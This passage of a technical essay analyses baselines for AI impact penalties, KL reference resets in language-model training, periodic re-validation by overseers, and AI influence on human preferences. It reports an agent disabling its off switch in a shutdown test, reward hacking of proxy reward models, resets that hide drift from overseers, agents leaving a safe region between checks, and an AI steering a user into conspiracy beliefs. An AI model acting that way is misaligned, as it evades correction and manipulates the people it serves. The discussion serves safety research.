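When the agent adds up these terms over an episode, discounting later steps by γ, the intermediate ones cancel and only the final distance remains. With the inaction baseline, the agent incurs a penalty once for its displacement and recovers it if it returns. But breaking the rescued vase also recovers the penalty, so the agent again has an incentive to offset.

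Turner and colleagues treat the choice of baseline as an assumption about what keeps the world well arranged for people's goals. A designer who chooses the initial state assumes that the world is already well arranged. One who chooses inaction assumes that processes already under way will arrange it, and one who chooses stepwise inaction assumes that those processes keep rearranging it in response to what the agent does. The stepwise assumption is reasonable for a factory robot that workers can walk around. It is weakest where drift matters most, because people who can't judge a new state have no clear basis for responding to it.

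### Inaction rollouts

In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline also misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. When it later hits the ground, the baseline already includes the fall, so the agent receives no penalty for breaking it.

An inaction rollout repairs this. The agent simulates doing nothing from now on, once from the state its action produced and once from the baseline state, and compares the two futures. In one the vase breaks, and in the other it never left the agent's hands. Turner and colleagues compare the futures at a single later moment, so they miss anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues use a weighted average over all later moments:

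rollout value of *s* = (1 − γ) × Σ γ*ᵏ* × *V*(*I ᵏ*(*s*))

*V* is the quantity the distance measure is based on, such as the agent's ability to reach some state, and the sum runs over *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the vase breaks after *k* steps, the penalty is γ*ᵏ* times what it would be for breaking the vase at once, so it approaches zero as the delay grows. With γ at 0.9, the penalty is 81% of its full size after a delay of two steps and about 0.5% after a delay of fifty.

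In Turner and colleagues' shutdown test, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables its off switch. At the standard penalty weight, the agent disabled the switch without rollouts but left it alone with them. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. Without a rollout, disabling the switch at the first step incurs a penalty of just 1, because an agent that waits can still disable it at the second step and end up almost as well off. With a rollout, the comparison is with actually shutting down, and the difference is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with the γ of 0.996 used in the experiments.

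Rollouts can't give the agent a reason to prevent harm that it has already set in motion. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts the broken vase, and the agent is penalized for it whether or not it then closes the door. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing leaves the door open, so the broken vase is now the default and closing the door brings no benefit. Under the inaction baseline, the agent is still at home with the door shut and the vase whole, which gives it a reason to close the door.

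*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a 2020 forum post by Victoria Krakovna (as Vika), gives a more serious case. An agent accelerates a car towards its destination, and the car will keep its speed unless the agent intervenes. A red light and a pedestrian are ahead. The agent was already penalised for the predicted collision when it accelerated, so running the light now adds no penalty, while braking would probably incur one. Rollouts therefore change when an effect is penalised, but each effect still becomes part of the baseline afterwards, and a long series of small effects can still add up.

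### Which effects the agent should undo

Closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent undoes something it did. A baseline that removes every incentive to offset therefore removes useful ones, and a baseline that makes the agent clean up delayed effects may also make it undo its task. Vika presents this as a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. Offsetting is useful when the effect was only a means to the objective, like opening the door to get to the store, but not when the effect was the objective itself, like keeping the vase whole.

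Krakovna proposes using the inaction baseline and protecting the task's results through the task reward. Instead of a single reward for lifting the vase off the belt, the agent receives a reward of 1 in every state where the vase is whole, so breaking it would forfeit all later rewards. She argues that designers can reasonably be expected to specify what an agent should achieve, though they can't list everything it should avoid.

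Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, states in which the task is complete can have harmful side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore them. Second, many tasks have no point of completion and earn reward gradually. Third, an agent that is rewarded for as long as the result lasts has a new reason to resist shutdown. They consider offsetting unsolved and suggest using a causal graph of the environment, so that the agent would leave alone whatever the goal state causes but be free to undo its own other effects. This requires a reliable graph and a distinct goal. Another response combines a fixed and a moving reference, for example by restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns its reward.

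Naiff and Goel point out that reversing an old change may cause severe harm, because people have since made decisions that depend on it. If an agent built a bridge ten years ago, families may now live on one side and work on the other, but matching the inaction world would mean removing the bridge. An overseer who orders a rollback after the world has drifted too far is ordering large-scale offsetting, which risks the same harm.

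### When doing nothing is unsafe

Both inaction baselines work well only when doing nothing is a sensible default. It is for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues note that a car on a highway is likely to crash if its driver does nothing. The problem is worse for the stepwise baseline, which is calculated as if the agent stopped acting at each moment of the journey. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that spills coffee in the car while driving on a winding road. The agent receives no penalty for the spill, because in the baseline the car leaves the road and the coffee spills anyway. The ordinary inaction baseline has the same problem if the AI takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

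Rollouts have a related problem. In the simulated future, the agent takes one action and then does nothing, so a robot that jumps can't prepare to land. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

A designer can replace inaction with a safer default, such as staying on the road, but someone then has to specify that default for each kind of task. A commenter on Krakovna's post suggested training a simpler policy to represent what normally happens. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy for agents that can delegate any decision to a human. The reference is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates. Although this reference is a level of performance rather than a world state, delegation could also replace inaction when the baseline is a world state.

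*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme for pricing what software agents do to ledgers, databases, legal commitments and other outside systems. The scheme compares each action with a default action at the same point in the agent's history. The contract fixes these defaults in advance, so an operator can't see the price first and then pick the default that makes the action look smallest.

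### Fixed baselines in a changing world

The world moves away from its initial state even when an agent does nothing. Turner and colleagues give the example of a clock's hands, and over a year people also move house, have children and replace their governments. Distance from the initial state includes all of these changes, so a cap on it could halt an agent that has done nothing. Naiff and Goel set this baseline aside because holding the world to it would mean stagnation. The initial state goes stale because nobody can return to it and few would want to, though people can still judge it as clearly as before.

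The inaction baseline changes with the world, but someone has to forecast it, and the forecast must extend further from the start with every step. Suppose each day adds an independent error of 0.02 to the forecast of where the world would be without the agent. Because the errors are independent, the typical total error grows with the square root of time and reaches 1 after 2,500 days, or nearly seven years. That equals the distance from the start to the edge of the settled region. By then, the measured distance from the forecast is a poor measure of what the agent has changed.

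People's reactions complicate the forecast further. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine sending the signal that starts the AI along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI staying off is then a real possibility, whose consequences the AI can estimate. But they acknowledge that if the signal failed, the designers would probably try again. A useful baseline has to exclude that second attempt, so the forecast is of a world where people behave unusually.

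Chaotic processes make small differences grow much faster than independent errors do. Lindner and colleagues warn that in a sensitive environment almost any action leads to a very different future from inaction. A heavy penalty on these differences then stops the agent from acting at all, while a light one allows real damage. Better prediction makes this worse, because the agent foresees more of the differences. Lindner and colleagues favour Armstrong and Levinstein's approach of comparing probabilities over many possible futures, though in 2021 they knew of no concrete method that used it.

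But comparing probabilities can hide interference. Krakovna and colleagues describe a room where a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should neither prevent these accidents nor break the vase itself. Suppose it prevents every accident but breaks the vase in one ninth of the remaining cases. The vase still breaks 10% of the time, so comparing the probabilities shows no impact. Krakovna and colleagues would instead compare each outcome with what would have happened under the same chance events, but they don't see how to do this outside a simulation.

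Even a perfect forecast of the inaction world would limit only the agent's own contribution to drift. In the impact literature this is intended: the baseline is there to filter out events that the agent didn't cause, and a bad outcome that would have happened anyway doesn't count against it. A re-anchoring scheme has to keep the world where people can judge it, whoever moves it. With an ordinary distance,

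displacement ≤ distance(*s*₀, *b*ₜ) + distance(*b*ₜ, *s*ₜ)

where *b*ₜ is the inaction world. If other people and natural processes would have moved the world 0.8 from its start, an agent that stays within a cap of 0.5 from the inaction world can still leave it at 1.3, outside the settled region. To notice this, an overseer has to track the distance from the start as well as the distance from the inaction world.

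## Hybrid baselines that combine a fixed and a moving reference

A fixed reference can limit total drift, but it goes stale. Hybrid schemes try to keep the reference current without the buildup of drift that a moving reference allows. A designer can hold a reference fixed for a while and then replace it, for example by restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns its reward. The designer can instead penalize departure from two references at once, one fixed and one moving.

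Researchers have tested these ideas mainly in language model training, where the penalty is β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. For a policy trained until it can't improve further, simple algebra gives the total drift each scheme allows.

### Worked derivation: what resets add up to

Suppose training looks for the policy that maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference

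The best policy takes the reference's probability for each response *x* and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward *r*:

new probability of *x* ∝ reference probability of *x* × exp( *r*(*x*)/β )

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing all the products by their sum makes them add up to 1.

A reference reset replaces the reference with a recent copy of the current policy. The next round of training applies the same factor, exp(*r*/β), again, so after *i* rounds the total factor is exp(*i* × *r*/β). A single round with the smaller weight β/*i* gives the same factor. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive this equivalence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ten rounds therefore weaken the penalty to a tenth of its strength, although β never changes.

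For example, if a response starts with a probability of 1%, its reward is 1 higher than that of every alternative, and β is 1, then each round multiplies its odds by about 2.72.

| Rounds completed | Probability of the response | KL divergence from the latest reference | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 nats | 0.01 nats |
| 5 | 60% | 0.12 nats | 2.09 nats |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.003 nats | 4.56 nats |

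An overseer who compares the policy only with its latest reference never measures more than about 0.12 nats. By the tenth round the measurement has fallen to 0.003, lower than in the first, and looks most reassuring, because the policy has already drifted almost as far as it can.

Even after resets, a response with zero probability under the original reference remains impossible, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. This rarely helps with language models, which give at least a tiny probability to almost any text.

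### Worked derivation: adding a fixed term

Now keep the original policy as a second, permanent reference with its own weight α. In each round, training maximizes

average reward − α × KL divergence from the start − β × KL divergence from the previous policy

The result is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of a response's probability divided by the probability of everything else. Let *s*ᵢ be the total change in a response's log-odds after *i* rounds, and let *r* be its reward advantage over the alternatives. Each round gives

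*s*ᵢ = ( *r* + β × *s*ᵢ₋₁ ) / ( α + β )

The change stops growing when *s*ᵢ equals *s*ᵢ₋₁, which happens at *r*/α. In full,

*s*ᵢ = ( *r*/α ) × ( 1 − ( β/(α + β) )*ⁱ* )

The weight β appears only in the part that shrinks with each round. The fixed term alone therefore sets the total drift, and the moving term affects only how quickly the policy reaches it. The next table tracks the same 1% response under resets alone and under two hybrids with α at 0.25.

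| Rounds completed | Resets only, β = 1 | Hybrid, β = 1 | Hybrid, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 26% | 5.9% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 35.5% | 35.3% |

Both hybrids approach 35.5%. A fixed penalty of 0.25 with no moving term would also reach 35.5%, but in a single round. Adding a moving term to a fixed penalty therefore gives an overseer more time to notice a problem but doesn't tighten the limit. Adding a fixed term to a scheme of resets creates a limit, as long as errors in the reward can't make *r* arbitrarily large.

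The same equation governs drift in the world if the penalties grow with the square of the distance. Suppose moving the world a distance *x* from its settled state earns a reward of *w* × *x*. At each step the agent loses α/2 times the squared distance from the settled state and β/2 times the squared distance from the previous state. If the agent picks the best state one step at a time, the world approaches a distance of *w*/α from its settled state, whatever β is. α must therefore be at least *w* to keep the world within the settled region, which ends at a distance of 1 in the earlier example. This requires the designer to know in advance how strongly the task will reward departure from the settled state.

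### Worked derivation: references that follow slowly

Instead of replacing the reference all at once, a designer can blend a little of the current policy into it after every update. The usual method is an exponential moving average:

new reference = η × old reference + (1 − η) × current policy

With η at 0.99, the reference moves 1% of the way towards the policy at each update. Suppose the blending takes place in log-probabilities, there is no fixed term, and the policy always reaches the optimum for its current reference. The policy's log-odds then stay ahead of the reference's by *r*/β, and each update moves the reference by a fraction 1 − η of that lead. After *t* updates the reference has moved by

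*t* × (1 − η) × *r*/β

When *r* and β are both 1, this comes to 0.01 per update. A thousand updates shift the log-odds by 10, as much as ten resets. If η is raised to 0.999, the same drift takes ten thousand updates. No value of η below 1 stops the drift, but adding a fixed term with weight α restores the limit of *r*/α.

In practice, developers average the model's weights, not its log-probabilities. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) analyses this version by assuming that the reward keeps pushing the weights in nearly the same direction with nearly the same force. Under this assumption, the gap between the policy and its averaged reference settles instead of growing if ℓ × β × λ is less than 1 + η, where ℓ is the learning rate and λ measures how sharply the KL divergence responds to weight changes in the direction where it responds most strongly.

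A stable gap still allows unlimited drift, because the policy and the reference can move together. It follows from Zhang and Ba's equations that, once the gap has settled, the policy keeps moving at a constant fraction of the speed it would have without a penalty:

(1 − η) / (1 − η + ℓ × β × λ)

When η is 0.99 and ℓ × β × λ is 0.09, that fraction is one tenth. It falls to zero only when η is 1, which makes the reference fixed.

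An averaging scheme can limit drift if it repeatedly reintroduces the original policy. Ackermann and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind called Elastic Reset, which keeps a running average of the policy's weights during training. After a set number of steps, the average replaces the policy, and a new average starts from the original policy. Suppose training moves the policy one unit per step in a constant direction, the average keeps 99% of its old value at each step, and the replacement happens every 100 steps. The policy reaches 100 in the first cycle and restarts from about 37. Later cycles start from about 60, then 75, with the starting points approaching 100. Each cycle adds 100, so the policy never gets beyond 200. Without Elastic Reset, it would be at 1,000 after 1,000 steps.

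### Resets in summarization

Ackermann and colleagues ran experiments that complicate the safety case for never resetting the reference. They trained small language models to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. A large "gold" reward model replaced human judges. It labelled pairs of summaries written by the initial model, and the researchers trained a smaller proxy reward model on those labels. They then trained the language model against the proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

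They trained with GRPO, which samples several replies to each prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They compared a KL penalty towards the initial model with the same kind of penalty plus regular resets, normally every 200 training steps. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the gold model rated the trained model's summary above the one in the dataset.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
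|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points in three models and made no real difference in the fourth. The smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one without them.

In tests with Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues found that resets worked better than weakening the penalty, even though the derivation implies that resets do no more than that. They plotted the gold model's score against KL divergence from the initial model for a range of constant penalty weights, and none matched the resets. They also kept the reference fixed but lowered its weight to β/*i* in round *i*, so that each round had the same theoretical optimum as the corresponding round with resets. This schedule did better than a constant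 weight but worse than the resets.

A third comparison set a fixed weight of 0.06 against a weight of 0.3 with resets. In theory, the two should be equivalent after five rounds. Their proxy scores were similar at about that point, but the run with resets scored much higher on the gold model. Identical policies would have scored the same, so at least one run had not reached its theoretical optimum, and the training path affected the result.

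Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the proxy's errors. A reward model can have sharp peaks, where a small change to a response raises its score a lot. They argue that these peaks are usually mistakes, because true quality should change more gradually. Early in each round, the policy's reward rose quickly and its updates were large. Once the reward levelled off, the updates shrank and the policy settled in a flatter region, where a small change to its weights reduced its reward less. The proxy's error on the policy's summaries also fell, so the next round started from a policy that the proxy could score more accurately. The new reference then kept the policy near that region, whereas a fixed reference would have pulled it back towards the initial policy.

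Two other results fit this account. Longer rounds generally helped, although rounds of 400 steps took too much computation to be practical. Resets changed win rates by only −1.4 to +1.8 points for direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that without a reward model there are no sharp peaks to avoid.

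### Resets in general instruction following

The advantage largely disappeared on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano, a commercial language model, labeled the preferences and judged the responses. The fixed penalty and the resets achieved win rates of 16.9% and 17.4%, respectively, with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, 27.6% and 27.1% with the 1.5-billion model, and 52.8% and 49.2% with the 3-billion model.

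Ackermann and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times for the 1.5-billion model, with a new initial model and a new reward model each time. The fixed penalty scored 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, averaging 30.4%, and the resets scored 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4%, averaging 30.6%. Resets scored higher only in the third run, which had the most accurate reward model. This is discouraging for the idea that resets can compensate for a poor reward model. The researchers also stopped each AlpacaFarm run early based on its win rate during training, which may have reduced the effect of the choice of reference.

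The best method at all three sizes used no reference. Ackermann and colleagues penalized the size of the gradient, which determines each update, to steer training directly towards flat regions. This gave win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. But it doesn't limit displacement, and the researchers warn that it could favour a region that is flat but wrong. A reward model that overrates every smiling face by the same amount would create such a region.

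### Whether a fixed reference is always safer

The usual argument for a fixed reference in language model training is that the reward model learned from judgments of the initial policy's responses, so it should be most reliable close to that policy. In the TL;DR experiments, however, weakening the fixed penalty produced worse policies than resetting the reference did, even when both had moved equally far from the initial policy. The result therefore depended on how the policy had changed as well as how far it had moved.

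A fixed reference may not always be safer. If a task requires a policy to move far from its original reference, keeping that reference and reducing its weight may expose the policy to more of the proxy's errors than a series of well-spaced resets would. A strict fixed penalty still limits displacement better, but it also prevents any improvement beyond the limit.

The results are much weaker evidence about a long series of resets. In their test of reset timing, Ackermann and colleagues trained for 1,500 steps, which leaves room for about seven resets at their normal interval. By the derivation above, fifty rounds with a weight of 0.3 would have the same optimum as a fixed weight of 0.006, a fifth of the lowest fixed weight they tried for Pythia 1B. The gold model could also rate every summary, however unusual, so the experiments always had a standard to compare with. An overseer has no such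 standard for an unsettled state, so the effect of changing the reference for summaries may be a poor guide to the effect of changing it for the world.

### Long training runs and averaged references

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, all with rewards that a program could check. As training went on, the KL penalty increasingly dominated the objective and the updates became smaller. The team therefore reset the reference to a more recent copy of the policy whenever performance on held-out problems fell sharply or stopped improving.

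At the end of the first stage, continued training caused a sudden drop in scores on Codeforces programming problems. After a reset, the model resumed training with the same settings and its validation scores improved again. Over all the stages, it gained 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles compared with the starting model. But each reset also cleared the optimizer's state, the record of recent updates used to choose the next update. Later stages also changed the data, the reward or the number of responses sampled. The recovery after the first stage is therefore evidence for the combined reset, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the new reference from the effect of clearing the optimizer's state.

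The team also reset the reference when KL divergence from it rose unexpectedly. Someone trying to limit total drift would treat that rise as a warning, but the reset returns the measured divergence to almost zero without reversing any of the drift. This may be reasonable when a program can check the rewards, because a correct proof is correct however far the policy has moved. When people's verdicts are the only check, the reset removes a sign that those verdicts may no longer apply.

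Averaged references have also improved results on tasks with checkable answers. Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. Replacing a fixed reference with an averaged one raised the model's mean accuracy on seven datasets from 31.2% to 34.8%. Their overall gain was larger, to about 42%, but most of it came from a better way of estimating the KL divergence. On six mathematics benchmarks, the averaged reference raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's mean score from 50.3% to 52.8%.

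Their experiments still needed some penalty, because training that updated all of the model's weights could collapse without one. WARP, an older method, also uses an averaged reference but applies the penalty to the whole response instead of each token. It reached only 10.6% on the search task. Zhang and Ba got their best results with η at 0.99 and an update to the reference every ten steps. Under the assumptions of the derivation above, such a reference would move about as fast as one that a developer resets every 1,000 steps. These gains are in accuracy, though, which can improve whether the model's total drift is large or small.

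### When refreshing hides the drift

Verma (2026) warns about this in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook based largely on training runs with one or a few graphics processors. The handbook lists "reference drift" as a common failure. The training reward rises steadily and the run appears successful, but KL divergence from the frozen reference keeps growing and performance on a separate evaluation falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. The policy is exploiting the reward function instead of getting better at the task.

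Verma recommends a KL weight of at least 0.001, ten times the weight that Liu and colleagues used, although programs calculate the penalty in different ways. Verma's advice on refreshing the reference is less consistent. The main text says that refreshing it about every 100 steps is safe only for an algorithm designed around a moving reference. If the reference is there to preserve the base model's abilities, refreshing it weakens the anchor, so Verma prefers to keep it fixed and either raise the weight or stop sooner. But the summary at the end of the chapter recommends a refresh every 100 steps without limiting this advice to algorithms designed for a moving reference.

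The derivation supports the caution in the main text. If each 100 steps completed a full round, three rounds at Verma's minimum weight would equal a fixed weight of about 0.0003, well below that minimum. Refreshing also hides the symptom Verma tells readers to watch for, a steady climb in divergence from the reference, because divergence restarts near zero after every refresh even if the policy is still moving away from its starting point. A developer who wants a moving reference for training can avoid this by also measuring divergence from a frozen copy of the original policy. In the ten-round example, the overseer would then see 4.56 nats as well as 0.003.

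## Periodic re-validation against a fixed reference

A frozen copy of the starting point limits drift only if someone compares the current state with it and acts on the result. Comparisons can take a lot of work, especially when people make them, so an overseer may run them at intervals instead of after every step. In periodic re-validation, the overseer stores a reference, lets the agent take *k* steps, and then measures how far the current state has moved from the reference. If the distance is at or below a threshold, the agent continues for another *k* steps. Otherwise, the overseer rolls the agent back to the last state that passed, or stops it.

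### Room for overshoot

Between checks, only the step limit restrains the agent. If no step is larger than ε, an agent that passes a check exactly at the threshold τ can be as far as τ + *k*ε from the reference by the next check. In the earlier example the settled region ends at a distance of 1, so the overseer needs

τ ≤ 1 − *k*ε

With ε at 0.01, the highest safe threshold falls quickly as the checks get further apart:

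| Steps between checks | Highest safe threshold |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0 |

If the agent keeps working while people carry out the check, the margin must cover those steps too. When checks start every 50 steps and each takes another 20 steps to finish, the safe threshold falls to 0.30. The margin has to cover an agent that moves steadily in one direction, even though one that wandered at random would typically move only about 0.07 in 50 steps.

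An agent can also leave the region and return between checks. Suppose the overseer checks every 50 steps but sets the threshold at 0.90. An agent at 0.90 can travel out to 1.15 and return before the next check. It passes every check, although it spends more than half its steps outside the settled region. A continuous threshold would catch this, as would the lower threshold in the table.

The formula has to change for policies because KL divergences don't add up like distances. For small changes, the square root of the divergence behaves roughly like a distance, so the overseer has to subtract square roots. Suppose the cap is 0.1 nats, each step is at most 0.00001 nats, and checks come every 50 steps. Subtracting the divergences directly gives a threshold of 0.0995 nats, but subtracting their square roots and squaring the result gives the safe threshold, about 0.025 nats.

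A developer can easily roll back a policy by loading a saved copy, but undoing changes to the world may be impossible or harmful, as with the bridge that families have come to depend on. In those cases the only good option is to stop in time, so the margin matters more.

### What to store

The overseer can store a description of the world, a copy of the policy, a fixed set of test judgments, or the evaluators' original standards, and each allows a different kind of check.

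| Stored reference | What a check can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the starting world, or copy of the starting policy | Displacement | Whether people can still judge the new state |
| Test cases with people's recorded judgments | Changed verdicts on those cases | Problems that arise only in new cases |
| Original standards, as written principles or a model of the evaluators' preferences | New states that the original evaluators would have rejected | Mistakes in applying old standards to new states |

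Armstrong's example of willing slaves shows why the choice of reference matters. A check against a description of the world could miss their arrival. Test questions about ordinary slavery would get the same answers as before, since nobody has changed their mind about it. The original standards apply to willing slaves but conflict with one another, and an overseer could treat that conflict as a reason to stop.

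### How repeated use wears out a test

A fixed set of test judgments becomes less reliable each time someone uses the results to decide what to try next. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with people's answers on record. If a developer lists the policies in advance, they can test 12 million of them and, by Hoeffding's inequality, still have at least a 95% chance that every score is within 10 percentage points of that policy's accuracy on new questions of the same kind.

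Suppose the developer tests policies that guess at random, reverses the answers of every policy that scores below 50%, and then combines all the policies by majority vote. Luck makes each adjusted policy about 1.3 points better than chance on this particular test, and voting combines these small gains into a larger one. The combination scores 60% with about 100 policies and about 79% with 1,000, but in both cases it is still right only half the time on new questions.

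The main problem with reusing held-out data is that later choices can depend on earlier scores. The number of policies a test can reliably score grows exponentially with the number of questions when someone fixes the list of policies in advance, but only about in proportion when each choice can depend on earlier exact scores. Doubling the test from 1,000 to 2,000 questions raises the limit for a fixed list from 12 million to about 6 quadrillion, but the number of random guessers needed to inflate a score by 10 points rises only from about 100 to about 200.

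An overseer can keep the test reliable for longer by reporting only whether a policy passed. Suppose a run has up to 100 checks and ends at the first failure. A policy then reaches a check only if all earlier checks were passed, so a given training procedure with its random choices fixed can produce only 100 different policies to test. If the overseer allows two rollbacks and stops at the third failure, there could be up to 166,750 policies, depending on when the failures occur. That is still well under 12 million. With unlimited rollbacks the number exceeds 10³⁰, and the guarantee no longer holds. How long the test stays reliable therefore depends mainly on how many rollbacks the overseer allows.

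*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in choosing a policy to deploy. If a developer estimates the risk of many candidate policies and picks the most aggressive one that looks safe, the estimate will tend to understate that policy's risk. The bias compounds over successive rounds, because optimization moves the policy towards situations where the estimates are less reliable.

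### When the validators have changed

Writing new questions restores a worn-out test, but the people who answer them may no longer judge as they did at the start. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose preferences change over time, partly because of what the AI does. In one example, the AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob values each exposure at −100 at first, but at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. Suppose the AI exposes him at each of ten steps, and doing nothing would be worth 0.

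| Preferences used to judge all ten steps | Total value |
|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | −1,000 |
| Bob's preferences at each step | +800 |
| Bob's final preferences | +1,000 |

If an overseer asks Bob at the end, he will say that everything went well. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual way of training language models on human feedback to the last row, because people judge a reply after it has had a chance to influence them. Recommender systems trained on clicks over time resemble the middle row.

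Using a person's initial preferences as a fixed standard can also cause trouble, because optimizing for them can change the person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If he becomes one, he will dislike it. An AI that maximizes his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, with a penalty of 10 per step under his new preferences.

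The mathematics doesn't determine whose preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the AI's influence seem desirable. For example, if the AI had been giving Bob music lessons that he hated at first and later loved, many people would side with the later Bob.

An overseer can at least check whether the validators' standards have changed by asking them the original test questions again. Different answers show that the standards have changed, but not whether the AI changed them. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a difference from how preferences would have developed if the AI had done nothing. An overseer could estimate that difference by also questioning people who have had little contact with the system, but only until the system affects everyone.

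Updating the standards at regular intervals doesn't solve the problem of drift. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who has become a conspiracy theorist. A system retrained on his current preferences may learn that he wants to remain one. Periodic re-validation also has a moving baseline if the validators' idea of what is normal changes with the world.

### Whether frozen standards lock in mistakes

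Freezing the original standards prevents this, but it also preserves their mistakes. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that maximizes the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy thought patterns, the chatbot may encourage them even if he would have come to question them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when designers record his preferences, the AI will keep him that way, and will convert him back if he changes his mind.

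A fixed record of a person's values can also become outdated. The forum post *AI models inherently alter "human values"* gives the hypothetical example of Gail, who likes archery, ukulele covers of game music and crafts. A video recommender records these interests perfectly and never updates them. Three months later, Gail is training for an archery tournament and finds the ukulele covers grating. The post argues that any recommendations, even random ones, would have changed Gail's interests. This thought experiment is about tastes and doesn't show how quickly moral standards change.

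The objection is weaker if the frozen standards only trigger a review. In the examples of Charlie and Bob, the AI maximizes the old preferences, so it has a reason to steer people back towards them. An overseer can instead use the old standards to decide when to pause the agent, and people can then let it continue if they conclude that their new view is better. Some risk of lock-in remains, because an agent that loses reward during a pause has a reason to stop people from changing their minds in ways that would trigger a pause.

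Another reply is to store people's preferences about how their standards should change. Such preferences already override Armstrong's penalty. The model that Carroll and colleagues use can't represent them directly, but they suggest extending it so that a reward function can score the change from one set of preferences to another. People might then approve of changes that come from education and reject those that come from deception.

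Two of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare would also permit some change. One evaluates each step by the preferences the person would have had without the AI. This allows for natural development but gives up any improvement the AI could have helped with. It can still push Derek into poetry, and it depends on a forecast that, like the inaction baseline, becomes less reliable over time. The other objective accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person finds it at least as good as inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this condition. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

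Lock-in is a good reason not to make an AI maximize frozen standards, but the standards are still worth keeping, because without a record nobody could tell that they had changed. A conflict between the old and present standards can start a review, which will take as long as people need to settle the question.

### SafeOpt

In the procedure so far, an agent that passes a check may continue under the same limit. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that also uses each result to enlarge the area in which the agent may move. One intended use is choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where some settings could cause pain.

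The algorithm starts with at least one decision that people know is safe. Each time it tries a decision, it receives a noisy measurement of the decision's value, and a decision is safe if its true value is at least *h*. SafeOpt assumes that value can't change faster than a known rate *L* as decisions become less similar. If ℓ(*x*) is a cautious estimate of the value of *x*, the algorithm accepts an untried decision *x*′ when

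ℓ(*x*) − *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*

Suppose value falls steadily from 1 at the start to 0 at a distance of 1, *h* is 0, *L* is 2 and the measurements are exact. The first measurement shows that everything within 0.5 is safe. A measurement at 0.5 extends the safe area to 0.75, and the next extends it to 0.875. The moves get smaller as the margin shrinks, so the algorithm never crosses the edge. But if the designer had wrongly set *L* to 0.5, the algorithm would have treated everything up to a distance of 2 as safe after the first measurement. *L* is hard to choose, and *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticizes most current methods for adding a critical setting like this.

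Small steps can't add up to an unsafe decision in SafeOpt, because *h* stays fixed. But SafeOpt doesn't limit displacement, so the safe area can extend far from the start if the measured value stays high. Armstrong's world with spaceships and unchanged morality could therefore pass the safety check.

SafeOpt considers the decisions within the safe area that might be the best or might enlarge the area, and tries the most uncertain one. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it tries only safe decisions and eventually finds one close to the best it can safely reach. The proof assumes that the value function is sufficiently smooth and the noise is bounded. The algorithm may miss safe decisions that lie beyond an unsafe gap (*BOATS*, 2024).

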